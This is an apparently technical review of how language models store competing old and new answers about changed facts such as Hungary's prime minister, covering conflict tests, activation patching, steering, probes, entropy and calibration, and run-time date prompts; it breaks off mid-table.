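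Most outdated answers in the sample do not meet the definition. In Llama, the old answer led in 54.0% of records. Adding the date reversed the lead in 7.3% of all records, or about one in seven of those where the old answer had led. In the smallest Qwen model, the share was about one in 22. In the remaining cases, either the new answer scored too low to count as stored or the old one stayed ahead even with the date. The paper concludes that the failure is a preference and not a gap in knowledge, but it selected cases where the new answer was available, so it does not show that outdated answers are usually a matter of preference.

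The 53% to 54% in the second column may not reflect much knowledge either, because a model that recognised neither name would favour the old one about half the time. Many of the offices are obscure, since "head of government" includes governors and the mayors of places such as Fântânele, a name shared by several Romanian communes.

Some of the reversals may be due to the wording of the dated question rather than the date itself. Llama favoured the new answer in 46.0% of records after the plain question and in 50.5% after the dated one. Since 7.3% of records moved from the old answer to the new, about 2.8% must have moved the other way, from the right answer for that date to the wrong one. In the smallest Qwen model, 2.4% moved to the new answer and 1.9% moved the other way, so the dated question introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. The threshold removes many of the doubtful cases,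 but a tester who finds a reversal should still try a second dated wording and a date in the old holder's term, such as October 2020, which ought to make the model favour Orbán again.

The paper also tests a second dated wording, which puts "In [year]:" before the plain question. This brings out the new answer in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. The sample includes only records where the "As of" question had already brought out the new answer, so these percentages measure how often the second dated prompt agrees with the first, not the share of all outdated answers that a date can fix. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" without giving a year worked in only 15% to 42% of the conflicts, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the year.

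Heads of state have the highest conflict rates. The date reversed the old answer's lead in 6.6% of their records in the weakest case and 23.5% in the strongest, two to three times the rate for the next kind of office. There are only 183 such records, so even the highest rate is only 43 cases. The rates are probably higher because both the old and the new holder of a famous office appear often enough in the training text for a model to learn both names. If so, the prime minister of Hungary is probably more like a head of state than like the average head of government in this sample, because few people write about most of the heads of government in it.

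The scores are a limited measure of whether a model knows current facts, partly because the "new" answer can itself be out of date. For example, one record in the sample has François Hollande replacing Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France in 2012. The plain question for that record asks who *is* head of state, and the test compares only those two names. A model that favours Hollande passes, even though Emmanuel Macron succeeded him in 2017.

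A high score for a name does not mean that the model will write it. When the year was put before the question, the new holder's name scored higher than the other name in 61% to 81% of conflict cases, but the four models wrote it in only 1% to 15% of those cases when they answered freely. Base models often don't answer questions. One completed a question about Sri Lanka with "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Models trained as assistants would probably do better, but the paper has no results for them. Anyone testing an assistant should therefore also collect freely written answers to both questions. That may be the only option for closed models, since the scores require the probability of a name that the tester chooses, which these models may not provide.

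### Looking at the layers between question and answer

The scores show which answer leads at the end of the computation, but not where it took the lead. Two methods for examining the earlier steps rely on the fact that a language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Attention components copy information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward components transform what is there. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

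The logit lens applies that last step early. If *x* is the vector after layer ℓ and *W* is the unembedding matrix, then

$$P^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W x^{(\ell)})$$

is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Repeating this for every layer shows, for example, whether Orbán leads from the middle of the model onwards or overtakes Magyar only near the end. The result is less reliable in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in a form that the unembedding can interpret.

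Activation patching can show that a part of the model influences the answer because it changes something and measures the effect, whereas the logit lens only observes. For example, the prompts "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" have the answers Real Madrid and Juventus. The experimenter runs the 2010 prompt and saves the vector at the last token of Ronaldo's name after, say, layer 15. The experimenter then runs the 2020 prompt, replaces the vector at the same place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. Since only the year differs between the prompts, if the model now favours Real Madrid, the saved vector must have carried information about the year, and later layers must have used it.

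Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, ran this experiment on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with facts that each model could already answer correctly for different years. The transplanted vector raised the score of the answer for its own year, lowered the score of the competing answer, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. They also found that the final token uses the year directly, and that feed-forward components in the upper layers turn this into a preference for one answer. The effects of the two routes add up, and how much each contributes depends on the kind of fact. For offices, 64% to 75% of the effect went through the subject's name, compared with only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

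This helps explain what a date does in the conflict test. It changes how the model represents the subject before the model selects an answer, rather than only making one name slightly more likely at the end. But Niwa and colleagues chose facts for which the date works, so their results don't explain why it fails for most outdated answers.

### Where the old answer can be reversed

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* applies activation patching to its conflict cases, copying the vector at the last token of the dated question into the run for the plain question, one layer at a time. Patching at the most effective layer reversed the old answer's lead in 72% to 85% of cases. Patching below about 60% of the model's depth had almost no effect.

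The rate peaks very late, at layer 23 of 28 in both Qwen models, 30 of 32 in Mistral and 31 of 32 in Llama. (The layers are numbered from zero, so 31 is Llama's last.) A high rate that late is not very surprising, because after the last layer the model predicts the next token using only the vector at the final token, so copying that vector from the dated run also copies that run's prediction for the first token of the name. The earlier layers are more informative. The rate comes within five points of its peak by layer 18 in Mistral and layers 22 to 23 in the others, so by then the final token already carries most of what the date contributes. This doesn't contradict the results of Niwa and colleagues, who patched the subject's name, where the date has its effect earlier, rather than the end of the question.

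A patch uses the dated version of the same question, so it can't show whether different conflicts have anything in common. To test that, the paper averages the change that a date makes to the vector at the peak layer across conflicts about the same kind of office. It then adds a multiple of this average to the run for the plain question, a method called steering. Adding any large vector might disrupt the old answer, so the paper also adds a random vector of the same length as a control.

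| Model | Reversed by the date direction | Reversed by a random direction | Date direction applied at an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7% | 17.7% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 31.2% | 45.6% |

The direction clearly matters in the Qwen models. Its advantage over a random vector is only five points in Mistral and seven in Llama, so the evidence for a shared "date direction" is much stronger in Qwen than in the other two families. The random vectors reversed between a sixth and a third of the conflicts, which suggests that the old answer's lead was small in many cases.

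The last column shows the results of steering at early layers, where patching had almost no effect. Steering there still reversed 41% to 46% of conflicts, which was less than steering at the patching peak achieved in the two Qwen models but more than it achieved in Mistral and Llama. The layer where patching has the largest effect is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene, which matters to anyone using patching to choose where to change the weights.

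Steering works poorly as a repair. On subjects not used to compute the direction, it reversed 32% to 54% of conflicts but also changed the preferred answer in 15% to 22% of cases without a conflict. Putting the year before the question reversed more conflicts and did less damage. The paper presents steering as a tool for studying the models and does not recommend deploying it.

### Models trained with and without contradictions

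In these experiments, nobody knows how often each model met the old and new names during training. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, controlled this by creating the conflicts themselves. They generated biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that changed the university or the employer. For instance, Niels Cavalli studies at the "University of Ukopnwm" in one biography and the "University of Ohfgrgr" in the other. The models have no earlier knowledge of these nonsense names, and each name begins with a different token, so the first token is enough to identify the answer.

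They then trained two copies each of GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, a mixed copy on all 3,000 biographies and a clean copy on one biography per person. The mixed copies gave the contradictory version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people concerned. This is close to the even split expected if the models reproduce the frequencies in their training text, where each version occurred once.

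Pham and colleagues tracked the models' uncertainty by applying the logit lens at every layer and computing the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of the two copies fell together through the middle of the model and separated only at layer 40. The clean copy's entropy then continued towards zero, while the mixed copy's rose towards 1. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

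So the mixed copy looks about as certain as the clean one until the last few layers, where the competition between the answers appears. This agrees with the late effect of patching in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, though the logit lens could miss an earlier conflict if it exists in a form the unembedding can't decode. The comparison also needs a clean copy of the same model. For commercial models, nobody has a copy trained without the articles about Orbán, so a tester who sees high entropy in the last layers can't tell how much of it comes from the conflict.

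Pham and colleagues next tried to make the mixed copy give the original answer by patching in the clean copy's attention output. They tested this on the invented people and on real subjects from DynamicQA, a collection of questions about disputed, changing and stable facts. The table shows the share of contradictory answers that the patch reversed at the most effective layer.

| Model | Invented people | Real subjects |
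|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Success rates were lower for real subjects than for invented people in every model, and less than half as high in two of them. Working on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component, gave better results, but success rates were still lower for real subjects. The most effective method, amplifying the 30 heads that contribute most to the desired answer, succeeded for 84% to 99% of the invented people and 48% to 78% of the real subjects.

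One reason may be that the two answers depend on more of the same attention heads when the subject is real. Pham and colleagues took the 30 strongest heads for each answer and excluded those that contributed strongly to both. This left an average of 7 to 14 heads per case for the invented people and 5 to 11 for the real subjects. A real subject and both answers have usually appeared many times in the model's training data, in contexts the experimenters don't control, so fewer heads contribute strongly to only one answer.

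However, Pham and colleagues created the "real" conflicts themselves, by replacing a fact in a passage about a real subject with a false alternative and then training the models on both versions. The contradiction came from further training on about 2,000 passages, whereas the old answer about Hungary built up from sixteen years of news reports. The results for real subjects are probably the better guide to an outdated fact, but they may still be too optimistic.

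Pham and colleagues also looked for a set of heads that handles conflicts in general. Heads that ranked among the strongest in at least half of the cases reversed only 3% to 29% of the answers about real subjects. They conclude that a separate circuit probably retrieves each answer and that the stronger signal determines the output, though they acknowledge that a finer search might still find a shared mechanism. If the circuits are separate, no single change would make a model favour newer answers over older ones, and each fact needs its own correction.

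### Finding conflicts without a list of changes

The conflict test requires both names, so the tester must already know that the office changed hands. It would be more useful to detect a conflict from the model's internal state after the plain question alone. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tries to do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the vector at the peak layer, and tests it on subjects not used in training. The probe's AUC, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.47 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.57 for the larger, 0.60 for Llama and 0.66 for Mistral.

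At the paper's main threshold, the probe for Mistral found 16 of the 71 conflicts among 1,337 test questions and raised 130 false alarms. The probe for Llama found 13 of 87 conflicts and raised 72 false alarms. Both probes still had expected calibration errors below 0.02, because conflicts make up only 2% to 7% of the questions and the probes mostly predicted that base rate.

A list of conflicts from one model is not much help with another, so a tester has to run the list of changed facts through each model separately. Of the 1,287 conflicts found across the four models, only six were common to all four. The two Qwen models shared 38, while Mistral and Llama, which come from different companies, shared 193. The paper suggests that similar training periods affect this overlap more than similar architecture does, though four models are not enough to settle this.

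Results have been much better on a related task, recognising facts that have changed since a model's cutoff. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to do this in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (also listed as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*). Across six models, the probes achieved an AUC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts that were not in their training data, using only questions about years after the cutoff. Methods based on the model's output, such as token probabilities, performed close to chance.

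These probes estimate whether the stored answer is out of date, not whether the model also holds the new one. Most of the changes came after the training text ended, so the weights held no new answer to recover. Since the model can't have read about such a change, the probe presumably relies on signs that go with change, such as how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe's score reflects the state of the particular model, because the same prompt nearly always scored higher on a model whose cutoff came before the change than on one whose cutoff came after it. That comparison does not fully rule out a simpler cue, because the year in the prompt may fall after one model's cutoff but not the other's.

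Training the probes required a record of 1,342 facts with the date of each change of holder. A trained probe might narrow down which other facts to check, but the tester would still have to look up who holds the office now before scoring the two names.

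## How two stored answers show up in the model's confidence

A user who asks about Hungary's prime minister has only the model's reply to go on and, unlike a tester with a list of changed offices, may not know there is a second name to check. If the weights store both Orbán and Magyar, the competition between them may show in the model's confidence. But confidence only measures how far one answer leads the others, so it can be high even when the leading answer is the old one.

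### Three forms of hedging

A model's uncertainty can show up as probability split between two names. After "The prime minister of Hungary is", for example, it might give "Viktor Orbán" 0.6 and "Péter Magyar" 0.4. If the software always takes the most likely token, every user reads "Viktor Orbán", and only someone with access to the token probabilities can see that the model gave Magyar 0.4.

The model's uncertainty can also show up as different names in different replies. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model names Orbán in about six out of ten conversations and Magyar in the other four. The answer can also change with the wording of the question. "Who is Hungary's prime minister?" might get Orbán, while "Who leads the Hungarian government?" gets Magyar. A user who asks once sees a single name with no sign of doubt. To notice the disagreement,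 the user would have to ask again, preferably in a new conversation, where the first reply can't influence the second.

Hedged wording is the only sign of two stored answers that every user can see. A model might write "Viktor Orbán, though this may have changed since my training data ended", or "Viktor Orbán or Péter Magyar, depending on the date". Such wording is weak evidence about what the weights contain, because an assistant that has learned to warn about its cutoff may do so for every office, including those that haven't changed hands. A reply that names both men also isn't always hedging, since "Viktor Orbán until 9 May 2026, Péter Magyar since then" is the full answer.

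### The same entropy for an outdated and a current model

Suppose that a model divides all its probability between the two names and gives the new answer a share *s*. The entropy of the division, in bits, is

$$H(s) = -s \log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

At *s* = 0.1 the two terms are 0.332 and 0.137, which add up to 0.47. At *s* = 0.9 the two terms are swapped, so the sum is the same. The table shows how the share changes as an update takes effect.

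| New answer's share | Most likely reply | Confidence in that reply | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Orbán | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | Orbán | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | Either | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | Magyar | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | Magyar | 0.9 | 0.47 |

A model that strongly prefers the old answer has the same confidence and entropy as one that prefers the new answer equally strongly. A successful update also makes the model less certain at first, then more certain. If entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88, an outdated model may be moving towards the new answer, or an up-to-date model may be returning to the old one. Engineers therefore need to know which answer is more probable to interpret the entropy.

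The model's calibration has a related problem. Suppose a tester asks who holds each of 20 offices that changed hands in the past year and takes the model's most likely answer each time.

| Offices | New answer's share | Reply | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | Old holder | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Old holder | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | New holder | 0.9 | 8 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups replies by confidence, so the eight confident outdated replies and the eight confident current ones fall into one group of 16. This group has an accuracy of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, so its gap is 0.4. The four replies at 0.6 confidence are all wrong, so their gap is 0.6. Weighting each gap by its share of the 20 replies gives an ECE of (16/20) × 0.4 + (4/20) × 0.6 = 0.44.

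Replacing every 0.9 with 0.5 and every 0.6 with 0 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the eight current replies would still have the same confidence as the eight outdated ones. Telling them apart requires information beyond these confidence scores, such as a list of current office-holders or the model's response to a dated question.

### Whether a split is a fault

If a model is asked in October 2026 who Hungary's prime minister is, and it gives Orbán a probability of 0.6 and Magyar 0.4, that seems like a fault, because the answer is not in doubt. For a user who wants to know who holds the office now, the right name should have a probability close to 1.

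The split can also be an accurate estimate of how often each name follows these words in undated passages of the training text. Training rewards a model for matching those frequencies, as the example of the 1,000 passages showed. The two judgements are consistent because one is about Hungary today and the other is about text written over many years.

Researchers similarly distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since the question doesn't name a sport. A clear question about an obscure or recent fact would be an example of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can know an answer and still give several valid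 replies because the question is ambiguous. Counting how often replies differ mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that common uncertainty measures become much less reliable when questions are ambiguous.

After a change of prime minister, the model can be split between two answers both because the plain question doesn't give a date and because the model may have read too little about Magyar. The dated question from the conflict test helps to separate these causes, since the missing date explains only the part of the split that disappears when a date is added.

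Models respond to dates in roughly the right way. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) measured the probability of facts after prompts with different years and averaged the results over 18 models. The probability was highest for years when the fact was true and fell gradually outside that period. The five best models distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones with win rates of 72% to 83%. The gradual fall is a problem for recent changes, because a date a few months after an office changes hands is still close to the previous holder's term.

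A developer who can't supply the new answer can still lower the model's confidence in the old one. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) did this by predicting how long each fact would stay true and reducing confidence in answers that had probably expired. Giving the system newer documents to search improved its accuracy, but keeping the old documents and adjusting its confidence improved calibration more. Subtracting the same amount from the confidence in every answer also reduced the ECE, but by less than adjusting each answer separately. With this method, confidence in "Orbán" would fall over time even if the model had never read about Magyar.

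### Semantic entropy, step by step

The entropy in the tables above assumes exactly two possible replies. Real replies vary in wording, and a plain count would treat "Orbán" and "It's Viktor Orbán" as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by computing uncertainty over meanings instead of word sequences. In its simplest form, the method works as follows.

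1. Ask the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the replies to vary. Suppose that ten replies contain "Viktor Orbán" four times, "It's Viktor Orbán" twice, "Orbán" once, "Péter Magyar" twice and "Magyar Péter" once.
2. Compare the replies in pairs, using a second model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Put two replies in the same group if each follows from the other. Here that gives seven replies for Orbán and three for Magyar.
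3. Take each group's share of the replies as its probability, 0.7 and 0.3.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, which is 0.88 bits. Without the grouping, the five different strings would have an entropy of 2.12 bits, most of it due to wording.

If the token probabilities are available, one can add up the probabilities of the replies in each group instead of counting them.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. An old answer isn't arbitrary, so the method can miss it. If all ten replies name Orbán, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten named Magyar. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions with unanimous replies had wrong answers. The method can also miss doubt that the model puts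 into words, because ten replies that all name Orbán with the same warning about the cutoff would form a single group.

The grouping can also produce the opposite error, counting compatible answers as disagreement. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the method puts them in separate groups. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) uses this example to argue that semantic entropy counts variety as uncertainty. Replies about who holds an office could cause the same error. "Orbán was prime minister until May 2026" and "Magyar is prime minister" are both true, but neither implies the other.

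For base models, the share of samples in the largest group is a good estimate of accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) took 50 samples per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, and small models did as well as large ones.

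Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration in terms of the training loss. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are correct. It could lower its loss by giving the leading answer less probability whenever that probability is 70%. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that training reaches this point, and support the conjecture with partial proofs and experiments.

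The proof applies to one set of questions at a time, and Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training has also removed the easy improvements on each test set separately. That assumption is plausible for trivia but much less so for offices that changed hands just before the training cutoff, because most of the training text names a former officeholder. A base model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions but badly overconfident about who now holds office in Hungary.

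### Whether changing facts make models less certain

If old and new answers compete in the weights, models should be less certain about facts that change than about facts that don't. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 5,689 questions about three types of facts. Static facts have one answer, temporal facts change over time, and disputable facts depend on viewpoint. The researchers separated static from temporal facts by counting how often editors had changed the Wikidata entry. They found disputable facts by looking for words that editors had repeatedly changed back and forth in controversial Wikipedia articles.

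Three assistants with about 7 billion parameters each answered the questions, first without any passage and then with one from Wikipedia. In half of the cases the passage was genuine, and in the other half its answer had been replaced with a different one. A case counts as *persuaded* if the model gave the passage's answer only after seeing the passage, and as *stubborn* if it kept its own answer even though the passage gave a different one.

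| Model | Entropy: static | Entropy: temporal | Entropy: disputable | Persuaded: static | Persuaded: temporal | Persuaded: disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more internal conflict about changing facts, but the entropies (measured without the passage) hardly support this. Llama-2's entropy was lower for temporal facts than for static ones, and the differences in the other two models were small. The measure itself may be part of the problem. They estimated semantic entropy as

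$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(g_v \mid x),$$

where *V* is the number of groups and *p*(*g*ᵥ | *x*) is the total probability of the replies in group *v*. This doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If ten replies name Magyar in ten different sentences, each with a probability of 0.001, their group has a probability of 0.01 and the formula gives 4.6 (with natural logarithms), although the replies agree completely. Counting groups would give 0 for these replies and could never give more than 2.3 for ten samples. Values between 10 and 19 must therefore depend heavily on how long or unusual the sentences were.

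In all three models, the share of answers that passages changed was 17 to 19 percentage points lower for temporal facts than for static ones. The number of edits was the strongest predictor of this resistance, ahead of how well known the subject or the answer was, but all the predictors together explained only 14% of the variation. Semantic entropy before the passage did not correlate with how far the passage moved the model (r = 0.003), so a model was no easier to correct when it was uncertain.

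Keeping the old answer explains only a small part of these models' extra failures on temporal facts. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer 17 points less often for temporal facts than for static ones, but it kept its earlier answer only 3 points more often (9.4% against 6.2%). In most of the extra failures, it must have given an answer that matched neither. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that later work by her group found that models resisted realistic documents less often than synthetic ones.

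### MuLan and the attempt to reconcile the results

Another benchmark from the same year, *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), suggested the opposite. *MULAN* sorted facts by the kind of relation instead of counting edits. A birthplace is fixed and has one answer, the countries that border France are fixed but have several answers, and a footballer's club changes over time. Including fixed facts with several answers lets researchers separate the effect of change from the effect of having more than one answer.

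Fierro and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the reply's first token. For Llama-2, it averaged 0.55 on fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 on fixed facts with several, and 0.28 on changing facts. Having several answers can explain only part of the drop from 0.55 to 0.28. Some of the rest may be because the model knew less about changing facts, as its answers on them were much less accurate. To test whether the models accepted corrections, the researchers gave them prompts with "Imagine that", an altered fact, and the beginning of a sentence to complete. Llama-2-Chat gave the altered answer for 53% of changing facts and 40% of fixed ones, so changing facts were easier to correct.

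In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated both studies, applied each one's methods to the other's questions, and added Google's Gemma 3 at three sizes (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters). Each study's main result held under its original conditions, and both held at every size of Gemma. On DynamicQA, the smallest Gemma had a persuasion rate of 71% for static facts and 56% for temporal facts, and the largest had 74% and 60%. On MuLan, the Gemma models were less confident about changing facts.

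Dey and colleagues did not find higher semantic entropy for temporal facts in the original models, so they didn't measure it on Gemma. MuLan's finding that changing facts are easier to correct held only for the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. In the other two sizes, the success rates for changing facts and for fixed facts with one answer were within one percentage point of each other, which is closer to a tie than to a reversal.

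Scoring each collection with the other's method suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the scoring method. With DynamicQA's scoring, passages persuaded Llama-2 on 80% of MuLan's changing facts and 70% of its fixed ones, which agrees with MuLan's original result. With MuLan's scoring, three of four models were harder to correct on DynamicQA's temporal facts, which mostly agrees with DynamicQA's original result. This is probably because the two collections use "temporal" differently. Of the 2,495 temporal facts in DynamicQA, 1,369 have an edit count of only 2, and an edit may only correct a mistake or replace a synonym. Some questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change.

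The identity of Hungary's prime minister is more like the changing facts in MuLan than like the identity of a film's director, so DynamicQA is weak evidence that a passage naming a new officeholder is especially unlikely to change a model's answer. Dey and colleagues leave open whether context reliably resolves conflicts over time. Low accuracy is another reason for caution. After they corrected a scoring error in DynamicQA's code, the three original models still answered only 12% to 18% of its temporal questions correctly without a passage, so much of the uncertainty in these experiments probably comes from models that had stored neither answer.

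### What assistant training does to the signal

The MuLan confidence figures above come from the base version of Llama-2. Llama-2-Chat, which was trained further as an assistant, had a confidence of 0.88 on fixed facts with one answer and 0.79 on changing facts. It was therefore about 90% as confident about changing facts as about fixed ones, compared with about half for the base model. Llama-2-Chat's answers about changing facts were only slightly better than the base model's.

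Training that rewards correct answers and ignores confidence can hide a split between two stored answers. Suppose that whenever a model divides its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, the leading answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the model samples in those proportions, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the leading answer, it is right with probability 0.6. This training therefore pushes the 0.6 towards 1, even though the evidence for the answer hasn't changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that developers optimise what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration.

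Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base version of Mistral-7B with two models derived from it and found a difference between training methods that fits this account. Calibration stayed fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written example answers with the same kind of loss as the base model. It became much worse after direct preference optimisation was added, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. Calibration on mathematical problems also broke down when models reasoned in writing before answering. Base models then became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the alternatives.

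*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared newer base models with their assistant versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE for confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer letters and for confidence the model outputs as a percentage.

| Model | Token probability: base | Token probability: assistant | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: assistant |
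|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The assistants answered more questions correctly but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) in every comparison. For token probabilities, the training raised the ECE by an average of 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03.

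The errors for stated percentages are so large partly because each model had to rate all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that rated every option at 95% would have an ECE of 0.70, about the same as the smaller Gemma assistant's. Such an assistant might say that it is 95% sure of Orbán and, in a separate conversation, 95% sure of Magyar. Asking about both names is an easy way to check for this, because the two percentages shouldn't add up to more than 100.

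The model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own reply. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. A tester who asks "How sure are you?" after the model has named Orbán should expect an inflated figure, and can compare both names fairly by putting them in the user's message.

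Most people don't use assistants to answer multiple-choice questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested free-form answers and also found that assistants were more overconfident than their base models. Olmo2's developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, and its calibration got worse with every stage of assistant training.

Measuring confidence differently didn't solve the problem. On a set of trivia questions, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.17 for token probabilities, 0.18 for stated confidence and 0.24 for a score based on semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, a harder set for the model, the figures were 0.45, 0.27 and 0.49. Stated confidence looks better here than in the multiple-choice experiment, probably because the model rated only the answer it had given. When Tan and colleagues used the base model's token probabilities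 for the assistant's replies instead, the ECE fell to 0.03 on the trivia questions and 0.25 on Natural Questions. If the developer has released the base model, it is therefore a better place than the assistant to look for a split.

Assistant training may not remove information about whether an answer is correct from the model's internal state. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's internal vectors whether its answer would be correct. They report that instruction tuning improves these predictions. Accuracy averaged over their 16 datasets rises from 69% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B but stays at 72% for Qwen3 14B, so the evidence that tuning does no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. A classifier trained on one dataset was often close to chance on another, so it is doubtful that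 one trained on trivia would detect an outdated answer about who is prime minister.

An assistant's split between two answers may still show up when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. The chat model could give much the same answer each time to one wording and a different answer to another. The comparison covers only one pair of older models, but it is a reason to test an assistant with several phrasings of the question about Hungary as well as with repeated samples of a single phrasing.

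## Supplying the date or the fact at run time

When a model gives the old answer, the easiest remedy is to change the text it receives along with the question, which leaves the weights as they are. Developers can do this in the system prompt, the instructions that their software places before every conversation, and can undo the change by deleting a line. For Hungary, a developer can state that today is 7 October 2026, state that Péter Magyar is prime minister, or give the model a search tool to look up the answer.

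### Stating today's date

Supplying a date can only bring out an answer that the weights already hold. In the conflict test, it reversed the old answer's lead in at most 7.3% of the records.

Some developers state the current date in the system prompt. Meta does this for Llama 3, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* The study uses two methods to measure how stating the date affects what year a model assumes it is.

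The researchers estimated what year each model treats as the current one in two ways. They asked it directly, with ten instructions such as to write a story that begins with the current year, and averaged the years it named. They also tested which verb tense it predicts after a given year. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was" or "were", and after a year well in the future it predicts "will", "is" or "are". The researchers tried one year after another and took the first in which the present and future forms together were more likely than the past ones. If a model gives the past forms a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.3 after "In 2023 there", but 0.4 and 0.5 after "In 2024 there", the estimate is 2024.

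The researchers then put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for 351 targets from 1900 to 2250. They tested a version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. It named the target year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, the model named the right year only 50.7% of the time. Other models vary widely, so the first two figures don't hold for language models in general, though people often quote them as if they did.

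| Model | Names the stated year | Verbs imply the stated year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
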